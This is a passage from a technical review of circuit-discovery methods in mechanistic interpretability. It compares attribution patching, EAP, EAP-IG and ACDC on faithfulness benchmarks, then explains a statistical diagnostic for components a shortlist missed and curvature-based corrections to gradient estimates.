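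Here m is the score with only the circuit intact, b is the full model's score on the clean prompts, and b′ is its score on the corrupted ones. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) measured an average logit difference of 3.80 on clean IOI prompts and 0.03 on corrupted ones in GPT-2 Small. A circuit that scores 3.05 has a faithfulness of (3.05 − 0.03) / (3.80 − 0.03), or 0.80. Faithfulness can exceed 1 if the circuit omits edges that make the right answer less likely.

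In the second step, the top n edges may include one from a head whose inputs are all outside the circuit. That head receives only corrupted values, so the edge is useless. An edge can also lead to a component with no path to the output. Hanna and colleagues avoid this second problem with a greedy search, which starts at the output and repeatedly adds the highest-scoring edge that leads into something already in the circuit. They found that this gave more faithful circuits than taking the top n edges.

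Researchers must also decide whether to rank edges by signed or absolute score. Ranking by signed score keeps only the most helpful edges, which gives a circuit that performs better but leaves out the harmful edges that are also part of how the model does the task.

### Recovering circuits traced by hand

Syed and colleagues introduced EAP and compared it with Automated Circuit Discovery (ACDC), a search based on activation patching. ACDC patches the graph's edges one at a time and removes each edge whose patch barely changes the output. Syed and colleagues checked both methods against circuits that other researchers had traced by hand for IOI, the greater-than task and the docstring task.

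They judged each method by how well it separated the edges in the hand-traced circuit from all the others, using the area under the ROC curve (AUROC). This is the chance that a random edge from the circuit scores higher than a random edge outside it, so a random ranking gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. EAP had the highest AUROC on two of the three tasks. On the third, ACDC did better when its output score was the KL divergence, which measures how much a patch changes the model's full set of output probabilities. EAP cannot use that score because the divergence is at its minimum in the unpatched model, where its gradient is zero.

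EAP could do this well even though its scores correlated only weakly with the exact effects, because recovering a circuit only requires separating the edges in it from the rest. On IOI, edges in the hand-traced circuit tended to have scores further from zero than other edges, and only six edges outside the circuit had scores beyond ±0.25.

These results do not show that the estimates are better than exact effects. ACDC is a search with its own thresholds, and Syed and colleagues could feasibly patch every edge separately only in the small docstring model. They also acknowledge that the hand-traced circuits are imperfect. On the docstring task, they got better results by running EAP first and then ACDC on the edges it kept, which suggests that exact measurements still helped.

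### Faithfulness on six tasks

Hanna and colleagues compared the methods more directly. They scored every edge of GPT-2 Small with EAP, activation patching, and their own method, EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG). EAP-IG blends the token embeddings of the clean and corrupted prompts in five proportions, runs the model on each blend, and averages the gradients. They then built circuits of 30 to 1,000 edges, or up to 2,000 on the two hardest tasks, and measured the circuits' faithfulness.

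Three of the tasks were IOI, greater-than and subject-verb agreement. In the gender-bias task, the model continues "The nurse said that" with "she" or "he". In the capital-country task, it continues "Tirana, the capital of" with the country's name. In the hypernymy task, it continues a phrase such as "diamonds, and other" with a category, such as "gems".

| Task | EAP and EAP-IG | Activation patching |
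|---|---|---|
| IOI | Both level off near 0.6 | Quickly passes 0.8 |
| Gender bias | Both pass 0.8 | Better up to 500 edges |
| Greater-than | EAP-IG about 0.1 higher in small circuits | No clear advantage |
| Capital-country | EAP-IG at least 0.2 higher at every size | No clear advantage |
| Subject-verb agreement | EAP fails below 1,000 edges, EAP-IG does well | Does well |
| Hypernymy | EAP about halfway at 2,000 edges, EAP-IG with KL divergence fully faithful | Not fully faithful |

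Exact scores gave a large advantage on IOI, at least when the output score was the logit difference, and a smaller one on gender bias. On hypernymy, EAP-IG's estimated scores produced a more faithful circuit than exact scores did. Hanna and colleagues are cautious about this result because the EAP-IG circuit may perform well partly by omitting heads that work against the right answer.

EAP's failure on subject-verb agreement shows that missing one edge can badly damage a circuit. EAP scored the edge from the input embeddings to the first MLP layer too low, although this edge is essential for the task. It also chose edges from many heads that had no inputs in the circuit. Hanna and colleagues remove such edges before testing, which left no edges in the 100-edge and 200-edge circuits.

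They also checked whether EAP-IG's better circuits came from more accurate scores, and the answer depended on the statistic. EAP-IG's scores had a Pearson correlation above 0.8 with the exact effects on every task, always higher than EAP's. But EAP had the higher Kendall correlation, and the two methods' average errors were nearly the same. EAP-IG's top edges generally matched the exact ranking better than EAP's only in lists of fewer than about 50 edges. That may be enough to explain its advantage, because a few edges near the top can determine whether a small circuit works.

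Averaging two gradients, one from the clean prompt and one from the corrupted prompt, did about as well as EAP-IG with five blends on every task except subject-verb agreement. In GPT-2 XL and Pythia-2.8B, EAP-IG again matched or beat EAP, but activation patching took too much compute to include.

### Overlap is not faithfulness

A circuit can contain nearly all the right components and still have low faithfulness. Hanna and colleagues found that the smallest EAP circuit for IOI containing at least 90% of the heads in the hand-traced circuit had a faithfulness of 0%. The equivalent circuit for greater-than reached 51%. On subject-verb agreement, at about 250 edges, the EAP circuit shared more edges with the activation patching circuit than the EAP-IG circuit did, but was far less faithful.

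When Hanna and colleagues ran each task's circuit on the other tasks, faithfulness correlated at 0.86 with overlap, the share of components the two circuits had in common. But the correlation came largely from pairs with very high or very low overlap. The capital-country and hypernymy circuits had an overlap of 0.58. The hypernymy circuit was 61% faithful on capital-country, while the capital-country circuit was only 20% faithful on hypernymy. Overlap is the same in both directions, so it cannot explain this difference.

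Syed and colleagues' success at recovering hand-traced edges with EAP shows that its ranking is informative, but provides little evidence about whether a circuit built from that ranking would reproduce the behaviour.

### Exact edge patching on the MIB benchmark

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, set up a standard benchmark for circuit methods. It covers IOI, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about colours, and school science questions, in four language models with up to 8 billion parameters. The benchmark tests faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and combines the results into two numbers:

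- The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size. Higher is better.
- The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between that curve and 1. Zero is best.

A method whose circuits all had a faithfulness of 1.3 would have a CPR of 1.3 and a CMD of 0.3. Mueller and colleagues rank edges by signed score for CPR and by absolute score for CMD, so the two metrics are computed from different circuits. They ran activation patching on every edge for three model-task pairs, and left out methods that took more than a week.

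| Source of the scores | GPT-2 Small, IOI: CPR | CMD | Qwen2.5-0.5B, IOI: CPR | CMD | Qwen2.5-0.5B, multiple choice: CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.72 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| Activation patching | 2.30 | 0.02 | 1.21 | 0.49 | 0.85 | 0.36 |
| EAP | 1.20 | 0.03 | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.07 |
| EAP-IG, blended inputs | 1.85 | 0.03 | 1.63 | 0.02 | 1.16 | 0.08 |
| EAP-IG, blended activations | 1.82 | 0.03 | 1.63 | 0.01 | 0.77 | 0.05 |

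In GPT-2 Small, exact scores gave the best results on both measures. In Qwen2.5-0.5B they did much worse than EAP-IG, with a CMD of 0.49 on IOI against 0.02 or less. Mueller and colleagues suggest this is because they used fewer examples for activation patching, given how slow it is, and because patching edges one at a time may not predict the effect of patching many together.

Exact scores also did badly on a small transformer that Mueller and colleagues trained to contain a known IOI circuit. The AUROC was 0.28 for activation patching, 0.73 for EAP and 0.81 for the better version of EAP-IG. An AUROC of 0.28 is odd because noise from using too few examples would pull it towards 0.5. Reversing the activation patching ranking would raise the AUROC to 0.72. One possible explanation is a problem with the sign of the scores, though Mueller and colleagues don't discuss it.

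In GPT-2 Small, the choice of replacement activations mattered more than whether the scores were exact or estimated. When EAP used an average activation instead of the value from the corrupted prompt, its CMD on IOI rose from 0.03 to 0.29. The benchmark tests circuits with values from the corrupted prompt, so scores computed with a different replacement measure the effect of a slightly different intervention.

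### What the two measures leave out

CPR and CMD give little weight to small circuits. Both measure size on a linear scale, so circuits with less than 10% of the edges account for a tenth of the range. A method whose circuits failed completely with up to 2% of the edges and worked perfectly with 5% or more would have a CMD of about 0.03, as good as EAP's in GPT-2 Small. Yet Hanna and colleagues were looking for circuits with 1% to 2% of the edges, since larger ones are hard to interpret. EAP's collapse on subject-verb agreement would barely affect either measure.

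A circuit with a high CPR can also behave differently from the model. Activation patching's CPR of 2.30 means that its circuits' average faithfulness was more than twice the full model's, because the signed ranking adds harmful edges last. This ranking is suitable for finding the components that support a behaviour, but not for learning how the model normally produces it.

Conversely, CMD can give a method a worse score for correctly identifying harmful components, as *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) points out. These components have large absolute scores, so they enter the circuit early, which lowers its faithfulness and raises the CMD. Mueller and colleagues intend CMD to measure how well a circuit explains the full algorithm, including its harmful parts, but a small circuit can still score badly if it contains those parts without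 the helpful ones they normally offset.

### Better circuits from the same kinds of scores

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition on the MIB benchmark in which three teams entered eight circuit methods. Several of the gains came from combining or filtering existing scores.

Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, averaged the scores from EAP, both versions of EAP-IG and edge pruning, which trains a mask over all edges to learn which to keep. On IOI in GPT-2 Small, this combination reached a CPR of 2.43, compared with 2.39 for activation patching on the same private test set in Mueller and colleagues' results. An average that includes three gradient estimates therefore did at least as well as exact effects, though the learned mask also contributed.

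Nikankin and colleagues changed how edges are chosen. Because an edge's EAP-IG score can be positive on one sample of prompts and negative on another, they resampled the training prompts and dropped edges whose scores had an unstable sign. They also reserved a fixed share of the circuit for positive edges and replaced the greedy choice of edges with an optimisation procedure. In Llama-3.1-8B, their method did better on IOI, with a CPR of 2.39 compared with 2.08 for EAP-IG with blended inputs, but worse on multiple choice, with a CMD of 0.45 compared with 0.14 for EAP-IG.

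Arad and colleagues conclude that no method was clearly best, since the ranking depended on the measure. They did not compare running times, and Mondorf and colleagues' combined method covered only three model-task pairs. Small margins over the baselines also need careful interpretation, because Arad and colleagues describe all their results as coming from the private test set, but their baseline figures match those Mueller and colleagues give for the public set.

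Zhang and Wang tested whether more accurate estimates give better circuits. They corrected each edge's score for curvature in several small steps, then compared the resulting circuits with those from EAP and EAP-IG on six model-task pairs. The corrected scores gave a higher CPR and a lower CMD than both methods on five of the six pairs. The exception was IOI in Gemma-2-2B, where EAP-IG gave a CPR of 3.29 and the corrected scores gave 2.15.

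These results also cast doubt on the poor result for activation patching in Qwen2.5-0.5B. The corrected scores are meant to approximate the exact effect of patching each edge alone, so they should produce similar circuits. In GPT-2 Small they did, with a CPR of 2.24 compared with 2.30 for exact patching. In Qwen2.5-0.5B on IOI, however, the corrected scores had a CMD of 0.018, while exact patching had 0.49. An approximation is unlikely to beat the quantity it approximates by so much if both use the same data. The poor result more likely comes from the small number of examples, or some other difference in how Mueller and colleagues ran activation patching, than from a weakness in exact effects. The comparison is imperfect, since the two studies also report different CMDs for plain EAP on this model and task, 0.15 and 0.04.

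### Why accurate scores can build a poor circuit

Even with perfect measurements, scores for single edges leave out interactions. If patching edges 1 and 2 separately changes the output by Δ₁ and Δ₂, patching both changes it by

Δ₁₂ = Δ₁ + Δ₂ + I₁₂

Patching one edge at a time does not measure the interaction term I₁₂. Testing a circuit means patching thousands of edges together, so the result includes the interactions among all of them. GPT-2 Small has about 528 million pairs of edges, too many to measure separately, and larger groups can also interact.

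An OR gate, in which either input is enough, shows how serious the omission can be. Its output is a + b − ab, where a and b are both 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. Patching a to 0 leaves the output at its clean value, 0 + 1 − 0 = 1, so the exact effect is zero. The gradient with respect to a is 1 − b, which is zero in the clean run, so the attribution patching estimate is zero too. The same is true of b.

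| Patch | Exact effect | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| a only | 0 | 0 |
| b only | 0 | 0 |
| a and b | −1 | 0 (sum of the two) |

Any circuit that keeps only edges with non-zero scores will leave out both inputs, and the output will fall from 1 to 0. More accurate scores cannot prevent this, because the scores contain no error. For changes δₐ and δᵦ, the full change in output is

(1 − b)δₐ + (1 − a)δᵦ − δₐδᵦ

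When a = b = 1, the first two terms vanish. The last term, the interaction, equals −1 when both inputs drop to 0. The name movers and their backup heads in IOI resemble the two inputs of this gate.

The underlying problem is that researchers score edges under different conditions from those in which they test circuits. In noising, an edge's score describes the effect of corrupting that edge alone while everything else stays clean. When researchers test a circuit with 1% of the edges, they corrupt the other 99%. An edge that is redundant when everything else is clean can be indispensable when most other edges are corrupted.

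EAP-IG reduces this mismatch because it blends the whole input, so all the components move towards their corrupted values together. Suppose a and b in the OR gate both fall steadily from 1 to 0. When both equal t, the gradient with respect to each is 1 − t, which averages 0.5 over the path. Each input gets a score of −0.5, and the two scores add up to the true joint effect of −1. These scores are wrong as estimates of the single-patch effects, which are both zero, but they lead to a circuit that works. This may partly explain why Hanna and colleagues found more faithful circuits with EAP-IG without finding consistently smaller errors. Zhang and Wang also note that moving all the activations together measures a different quantity from the effect of one component alone.

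ACDC handles the gate differently. If it tests a first, it finds no effect and removes a. When it then tests b, the output falls to 0, so it keeps b. The resulting circuit is faithful but incomplete, because it omits a, which could have produced the same output.

### A method that does worse head by head

GIM, a method by Edin and colleagues, changes how the gradient passes through the attention softmax. When a patch makes a head attend less to one token, the softmax spreads that attention over the other tokens, which may carry similar information and partly make up for the loss. GIM removes the part of the gradient that reflects this compensation. Zhang and Wang describe it as designed for circuit faithfulness.

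On individual attention heads, GIM's top-5 relative error was significantly higher than plain attribution patching's in 12 of 13 pairs of model and task. On IOI in GPT-2 Small, the error rose from 18% to 55%. On factual completion in Llama-3.1-8B, it rose from 53% to 71%, and the overlap with the true top five heads fell from 46% to 24%. The error improved only on greater-than in GPT-2 Small, from 44% to 41%, but GIM's overlap with the true top heads was still slightly lower.

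The OR gate suggests why a method for building circuits might do this. The exact effect of patching one head includes any compensation by the rest of the model, so an estimate that ignores compensation will tend to be too large. When a circuit test corrupts most of the model at once, less of the model is left to compensate, so the larger score may be more useful.

Two details weaken the contrast. Zhang and Wang did not include GIM in their MIB comparison, so their results show that it is worse for single heads but do not test whether it builds better circuits. Their single-head results also depend on the statistic used. In a separate test on Pythia-410M with 20 prompts, GIM lowered the median error for attention heads from 4.4% to 2.6%. GIM may improve the estimate for a typical head but worsen it for the most important heads.

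### How much circuits vary anyway

Differences between an estimated circuit and an exact one mean little unless they are larger than the differences between two circuits found by the same method. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Peyrard and Portet found that EAP-IG's scores vary considerably from one input to another, and that its results are sensitive to the prompts and settings a researcher chooses. The unstable signs that Nikankin and colleagues filtered out are an example of the same problem.

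The variation persists with activation patching. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) used ACDC to extract 75 circuits from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The task was to copy a token that had followed the same sequence earlier in the prompt. The tokens came from four frequency bands, from rare to common, plus a mixed control, and the search ran three times for each model and token set.

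The circuits for rare and common tokens contained different edges, but this may not reflect different mechanisms. Edges found for one frequency band also improved performance on the others, and in all but the smallest model, a core of edges shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuit's performance. Repeated searches within one band also gave different edges that did the same job. To check their tests, Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow two different rules, and they detected separate mechanisms in those models.

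This can happen with the OR gate because ACDC removes whichever input it tests first. A small change in the prompts or the order of testing can therefore produce a circuit with a instead of b. The two circuits are equally faithful but share no inputs. If an EAP circuit and an activation patching circuit have 70% of their edges in common, the other 30% may reflect errors in the estimate or a choice between equivalent edges. Comparing two activation patching circuits from different samples of prompts would show how much disagreement to expect without any estimation error.

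The testing method can create even larger differences. Some studies keep every outgoing edge of any component in the circuit, instead of only the edges the search selected. Makou and colleagues found that this raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. Hanna and colleagues patched individual edges, so their faithfulness figures do not have this problem.

The MIB results roughly show how much the choice of test examples matters. For EAP on multiple choice in Qwen2.5-0.5B, the CMD was 0.07 on the public test set and 0.12 on the private one, with 50 examples in each. For the easier science questions in Llama-3.1-8B, with 1,188 examples in each set, it was 0.11 and 0.20. Differences of 0.01 or 0.02 between methods on these tasks are too small to interpret without confidence intervals. Results on IOI were more stable, and most methods differed by 0.02 or less between the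 two sets. EAP's complete failure on subject-verb agreement and the gap between 0.6 and 0.8 on IOI in GPT-2 Small are large enough to take more seriously.

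## Bounding what a shortlist has missed

A researcher who has measured every component on a shortlist still knows nothing certain about the components left off it. The estimates can't identify the misses, because a missed component is one whose effect was underestimated. Kramár and colleagues therefore propose a diagnostic that patches the remaining components in random groups. It gives an upper limit on the effect of any component the shortlist missed, such as "with 99% confidence, no remaining component has an effect above 0.09".

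### Patching random groups

The diagnostic applies subsampling, one of the search methods from the AtP* benchmark, to the components left off the shortlist. It takes five steps:

1. Rank all components by their AtP* estimates and set aside the top K.
2. Form a random group from the rest, including each component independently with a small probability p.
3. Pick a prompt pair at random, patch the whole group at once, and record the change in the output score.
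4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are m groups.
5. For each remaining component, subtract the average change in the runs that left it out from the average change in the runs that patched it. Call this difference D.

Every run provides data on every component, since each component is either in the group or out of it. The program only has to store a count, a running sum and a running sum of squares for each one, which is manageable even for millions of neurons.

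### The test for one component

The null hypothesis here is that the component's effect is at least θ in absolute size, rather than the usual null of no effect, because the researcher wants to rule out a large effect. Too little data therefore leads to a high bound rather than false reassurance.

Kramár and colleagues use Welch's t-test, which allows the two sets of runs to differ in number and spread:

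t = (θ − |D|) / SE, where SE = √(s₊²/n₊ + s₋²/n₋)

Here n₊ and s₊ are the number of runs that patched the component and the standard deviation of their results, and n₋ and s₋ are the same quantities for the runs that left it out. At 99% confidence, the test rejects the null hypothesis when t is above roughly 2.33, or slightly more when there are few runs. The smallest θ the test can reject is therefore |D| plus about 2.33 standard errors.

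Suppose a researcher patches 10,000 groups with p = 0.03, so about 300 contain a given component and 9,700 do not. The standard deviation is 0.5 in both sets, and the observed difference is 0.02.

SE = 0.5 × √(1/300 + 1/9,700) ≈ 0.0293

99% bound = 0.02 + 2.34 × 0.0293 ≈ 0.089

With four times as many groups, the standard error halves. If the observed difference stays at 0.02, the bound falls to about 0.054.

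Nearly all of the standard error comes from the 300 runs that include the component. Raising p would increase the number of these runs, but it would also make the groups larger and their results more variable. If effects are additive and there is only one prompt pair, the variance of the results is p(1 − p)S, where S is the sum of the squared effects of the components being sampled. The standard error simplifies to √(S/m), which doesn't depend on p.

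This is also why it helps to keep the shortlisted components out of the groups. In the example, S is about 8.6. Adding back two components with effects of 3 and 2 would raise it to 21.6 and make every standard error about 60% larger.

### From one component to all of them

Each remaining component has its own bound, and the overall bound is the largest of these. Kramár and colleagues find it with a binary search for the lowest θ that the test can reject for every component. (Their appendix says "largest", which must be a slip, since the test can also reject any higher threshold.)

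Researchers who run many tests usually have to make each one stricter. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024), which tests whether a proposed circuit contains unnecessary edges, divides the significance level by the number of edges tested, because it draws a separate conclusion about each edge and every test adds another chance of error.

The diagnostic draws only one conclusion, that all the remaining components have effects below θ. If one of them has an effect of θ or more, the diagnostic can reach this conclusion only by rejecting the null hypothesis for every component, including that one. The chance of rejecting that one is at most 1%, and requiring the other tests to reject as well can only lower the chance of error. The largest p-value among the components is therefore a valid p-value for the whole claim. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple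 metrics* (2024) gives a short proof of this rule for product experiments that must pass several tests at once. *Power Under Multiplicity Project (PUMP)* (2021) points out that the rule is often stricter than necessary. For example, if two components have effects of θ or more and their tests are independent, the chance of wrongly rejecting both null hypotheses is at most 0.01%, not 1%.

The bound still loosens as the number of components grows, because the largest of many noisy differences tends to grow with their number. The table shows typical results for the example's standard error, assuming every true effect is zero and the noise is independent between components.

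| Remaining components | Largest observed difference | 99% bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| 10,000 | 0.12 | 0.19 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.15 | 0.21 |

Even if none of a million components had any effect, testing 10,000 groups would typically only rule out effects above 0.21. Lowering this bound to 0.05 would take about 18 times as many groups.

The rule also requires the researcher to fix the list of remaining components before looking at the results. Suppose the shortlist has missed 50 components with effects of θ or more, and each has a 1% chance of passing the test by luck. If the researcher measures all the components that fail, adds them to the shortlist, and uses the same data to declare the rest small, the chance that at least one of the 50 is wrongly declared small is about 39%, assuming independent errors. Drawing new groups after extending the shortlist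 avoids this problem.

### Results on Pythia-12B

Kramár and colleagues tried the diagnostic on Pythia-12B with a shortlist of 1,024 components. They calculated bounds at 90%, 99% and 99.9% confidence for increasing numbers of groups and compared these bounds with the exact effects, which they already had.

In one case, which used a single prompt pair, AtP* had missed one component with a large effect. The bound fell fairly early to about the size of that effect, and it could not validly go lower. In the other case, which used a set of prompt pairs, AtP* had missed no component with a large effect, and the bound kept falling as data accumulated. The paper shows these results only as plots for a few tests in one model, so they demonstrate that the method can work but not how often its bounds hold.

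If the bound stops falling, the component with the largest observed difference is the likely cause. One forward pass is enough to measure that component's exact effect on a single prompt pair.

For a single prompt pair, the diagnostic takes more compute than measuring the shortlist. Measuring 1,024 shortlisted components takes 1,024 forward passes, and patching 10,000 groups takes almost ten times as many. With 120 prompt pairs, measuring the shortlist on every pair takes 122,880 passes, but the diagnostic still takes only 10,000 because it can patch each group on just one pair, varying the pair from group to group. Differences between prompts add noise, which offsets some of this advantage, but Kramár and colleagues found that the diagnostic took substantially less compute than measuring the shortlist in their test with many pairs. They suggest running it when misses would matter and skipping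 it otherwise.

### When effects do not add up

Like the subsampling search, the diagnostic is biased by p times the sum of a component's interactions with the other components being sampled. Suppose a component has an exact effect of 0.1, its interactions sum to −2, and p = 0.03. The observed difference will average 0.1 − 0.06 = 0.04. As more groups are sampled, the bound will approach 0.04 and eventually exclude the true effect of 0.1 while appearing reliable.

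Lowering p to 0.01 reduces the bias to −0.02, so the observed difference averages 0.08. A researcher could run the diagnostic at both values and extend the line through 0.04 and 0.08 to p = 0, which gives the correct 0.1. This is exact only if components interact in pairs, because interactions among three or more components add terms in p² and higher powers. A large shift between the two values of p would still be a warning that the bound is unreliable. Kramár and colleagues found that values of p above 0.03 consistently did worse in their search experiments, and they did not try any below 0.01.

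Small probabilities can still mean large interventions. On the seven-token city prompt, 3% of Pythia-12B's neurons is more than 150,000 neurons patched at once.

Joint effects can be far from additive. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) reports results from patching attention heads in GPT-2 Small on 1,000 IOI prompt pairs. Patching the 26 heads of the known circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, and patching the other 118 lowered it by 1.44. These effects sum to 6.19, but patching all 144 heads together lowered the logit difference by only 3.68. This is a much harsher test of additivity than patching 1% to 3% of the components, and it includes the important heads that the diagnostic would set aside.

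How serious the problem is depends on the choice of prompts. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the interaction between a component and the rest of the model is limited by how far the corruption moves each of them and by how sharply the score curves. They measured the interaction's effect by comparing noising and denoising, which would give the same result if there were no interaction. On IOI in GPT-2 Small, the rank correlation between the two was 0.919 when the corruption swapped the names and 0.509 when it changed the prompt more. The same reasoning suggests that the diagnostic's bias should be smaller when the two prompts are similar.

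### Rare effects and repeated checks

Welch's test assumes that the results are roughly normally distributed and not skewed. This is plausible for a single prompt pair if effects are additive, because each result is then the sum of many small, independent contributions. Kramár and colleagues found that the assumption tended to hold in their data. They suggest a bootstrap test, which resamples the observed results instead of assuming a normal distribution, as a more reliable but slower alternative.

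Neither test can account for an effect that never appears in the data. Suppose a component matters on only one of 120 prompt pairs, perhaps because it responds to a particular name. With 10,000 groups and p = 0.03, only about 2.5 runs will combine that component with that pair, and there is an 8% chance that none will. In that case the component would appear to have no effect, and resampling could not reveal the error. Using every prompt pair equally often for each component would prevent this.

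The bound also becomes less reliable if a researcher checks it after every batch and stops once it looks low enough. Welch's test gives the stated confidence only when the number of groups is chosen in advance, because each extra check is another chance to stop on a lucky result. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) addresses this problem for other patching experiments by using confidence sequences, which are intervals that remain valid however often the researcher checks them. These intervals also don't require normally distributed data, but they do require scores within a known range, so the researcher may have to clip extreme values.

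The simplest sequences in Asiaee's paper are wide, and they needed 1,875 samples to show that a 13-head IOI circuit in GPT-2 Small restores at least 90% of the clean score on average. A version that adapts to the variance of the data needed 102. A similar method could replace Welch's test in the diagnostic, and the rule about the largest p-value would still apply.

### Effects that cancel across prompts

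With more than one prompt pair, the diagnostic bounds the size of the average signed effect. If a component's positive and negative effects cancel exactly, the diagnostic will correctly place it below any threshold. This matches Kramár and colleagues' definition of importance, but a researcher may well want to know about such a component.

The AtP* ranking averages absolute values, so a component like this can still make the shortlist. But if its estimates are close to zero on every prompt, neither the ranking nor the diagnostic will find it. Running the diagnostic separately on each prompt pair would reveal it, but would take more compute because the pairs would no longer share groups. A compromise is to split the prompts into a few types on which a component might have opposite effects, such as the two orders of the names in IOI, and compute a bound for each type.

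### What the bound covers

Suppose the researcher has measured every component on the shortlist and the bound is 0.089. If the assumptions hold, the researcher can be 99% confident that the shortlist includes every component with an effect above 0.089. That would be reassuring if the main components already found had effects of 1 or 2, but not if they had effects of 0.1.

The bound limits the size of the largest miss but not the number of misses. Thousands of components could each have an effect just below 0.089 and together account for much of the behaviour. The spread of the results gives a rough limit on their number. In the example, if effects add up on a single prompt pair, the squared effects of the remaining components sum to about 8.6, so at most 8.6 / 0.05², or about 3,400, of them could have effects of 0.05 or more. This limit is loose, but it requires no extra runs.

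The bound also applies only to the effects of patching components one at a time. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed the three name mover heads in GPT-2 Small and found that the logit difference on IOI, originally 2.57, fell by only 0.28 because backup heads took over. Removing the name movers and the eight known backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects. A backup that does nothing until another head is removed has an exact effect near zero when patched alone, so a valid bound can't rule out that the shortlist missed it.

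To find these heads, Gong and colleagues measured each head's effect before and after removing the name movers, then ranked heads by how much the effect grew. This ranking separated the known backups from other heads with an AUROC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for AtP*'s GradDrop estimates from the intact model. Comparing AtP* estimates before and after removal did almost as well, at 0.938. AtP* can therefore find backups if the researcher already knows which heads to remove. Some interactions may be harder to detect. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) proves that, in idealised cases where one site affects another linearly, patching one site at a time can completely miss a term that multiplies the two sites' values.

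### Later methods and other guarantees

Later studies seem to have used AtP*'s estimates more than its diagnostic. Zhang and colleagues, for example, cite the paper for its fixes to attribution patching. Patching random groups has spread further, mostly to rank components. *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation* (2024) disables random groups of components and fits a linear regression that predicts the output based on which ones are disabled. Regression can use the data more efficiently than a difference between two averages because it accounts for the other members of each group instead of treating them as noise.

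In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for attention heads that models need for tasks such as arithmetic and coding. They used the Lasso, a form of regression that sets most components' effects to exactly zero, and matched a greedy search with up to 50 times fewer evaluations. The method assumes that only a few heads matter and that their effects roughly add up. The Lasso also sets weak or noisy effects to zero, so a zero does not show that a head's effect is small.

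One of their refinements, choosing groups so that each head appears about equally often, makes the estimates more stable and could improve the diagnostic. With purely random groups, the least-sampled of a million components might appear in only about 220 of 10,000 runs instead of the expected 300, which widens its bound. *ProxySPEX* (2025) drops the additivity assumption and also estimates interactions between heads, but it too finds important heads without bounding the effects of those it misses.

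Several papers offer guarantees about circuits, but these don't bound how much a circuit has missed. Asiaee's intervals are for the average share of the clean score that a circuit restores. The three name movers alone restored an estimated 96.4%, and 840 samples were enough to certify that they restore at least 95%. The hand-traced IOI circuit has 23 other heads, so a circuit can pass this test while omitting most of the known mechanism.

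*Certified Circuits* (2026) repeatedly deletes random examples from a dataset, reruns a circuit-finding algorithm and counts how often each component is included. It then certifies, with high confidence, which decisions to include or exclude a component would stay the same under a limited number of changes to the dataset. If attribution patching missed the same component every time, this procedure could certify the component's exclusion.

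*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses software that proves properties of neural networks. For vision models, it finds circuits that provably agree with the full model over a continuous range of inputs or patched values, and circuits that are provably minimal in various senses. These proofs do not depend on sampling, but they cover only what the circuit does, not the effects of components outside it. A circuit could agree with the model on every input in the range and still leave out a component that duplicates the function of one inside it.

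## Predicting errors from curvature

The random-group diagnostic checks a shortlist with thousands of extra forward passes. Zhang and Wang instead predict which estimates are wrong by measuring how sharply the output score curves at the unpatched activation. They use this curvature to score each estimate's reliability and to correct the estimates that look unreliable. Neither step requires activation patching, but for a single component the calculation takes more compute than measuring the exact effect.

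### The error expansion

Suppose we move the activation gradually from a to a + δ. Let s(t) be the rate at which the score changes when a fraction t of the move is complete. The exact effect of the patch is the average of s(t) over the move, while attribution patching uses only the starting value, s(0). If s(t) changes at a constant rate c, its average is s(0) + c/2, so the estimate is off by c/2.

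For an activation made of many numbers, c = δᵀHδ. Here H is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of the score at a. Each entry gives the rate at which the slope for one number changes as another number changes. In a real network the curvature also changes along the way, which adds a remainder Φ:

error: E = Δ − Δ̂ = ½ δᵀHδ + Φ

If the Hessian changes by at most L per unit of distance along the path, the remainder is at most L‖δ‖³/6, where ‖δ‖ is the length of δ. Halving ‖δ‖ divides the second-order term δᵀHδ by four and the bound on the remainder by eight. The second-order term therefore accounts for most of the error in small patches, but the remainder can be larger in large ones.

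### The reliability score

Zhang and Wang divide the predicted error by the size of the estimate:

R = |δᵀHδ| / (2|Δ̂|)

A score of 0.1 means that the second-order correction would change the estimate by 10%. At a score of 1, the correction would double the estimate or cancel it. If the estimate is exactly zero, the score is treated as infinite. Ideally the score would divide by the exact effect, but measuring that requires activation patching, so it divides by the estimate instead. As a result, a component that hardly matters can get a very high score just because its estimate is close to zero.

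The calculation doesn't require the full Hessian. The output of one attention head in GPT-2 Small has 64 numbers, so its Hessian has 4,096 entries, but a Hessian-vector product gives Hδ directly:

1. Run the model forward and backward to get the gradient, and keep the record of how the program calculated it.
2. Multiply the gradient by δ and add up the products, which gives a single number.
3. Run a second backward pass from that number. Its gradient with respect to the activation is Hδ.
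4. Multiply Hδ by δ and add up the products to get δᵀHδ.

Compared with attribution patching, this takes one extra backward pass. On Pythia-410M, it raised the time per prompt from 0.8 to 2.2 seconds.

### Screen, flag, fix

In the proposed workflow, the researcher screens all components with attribution patching, flags those whose reliability score is at or above a threshold such as 0.3, and corrects only the flagged estimates by adding ½ δᵀHδ.

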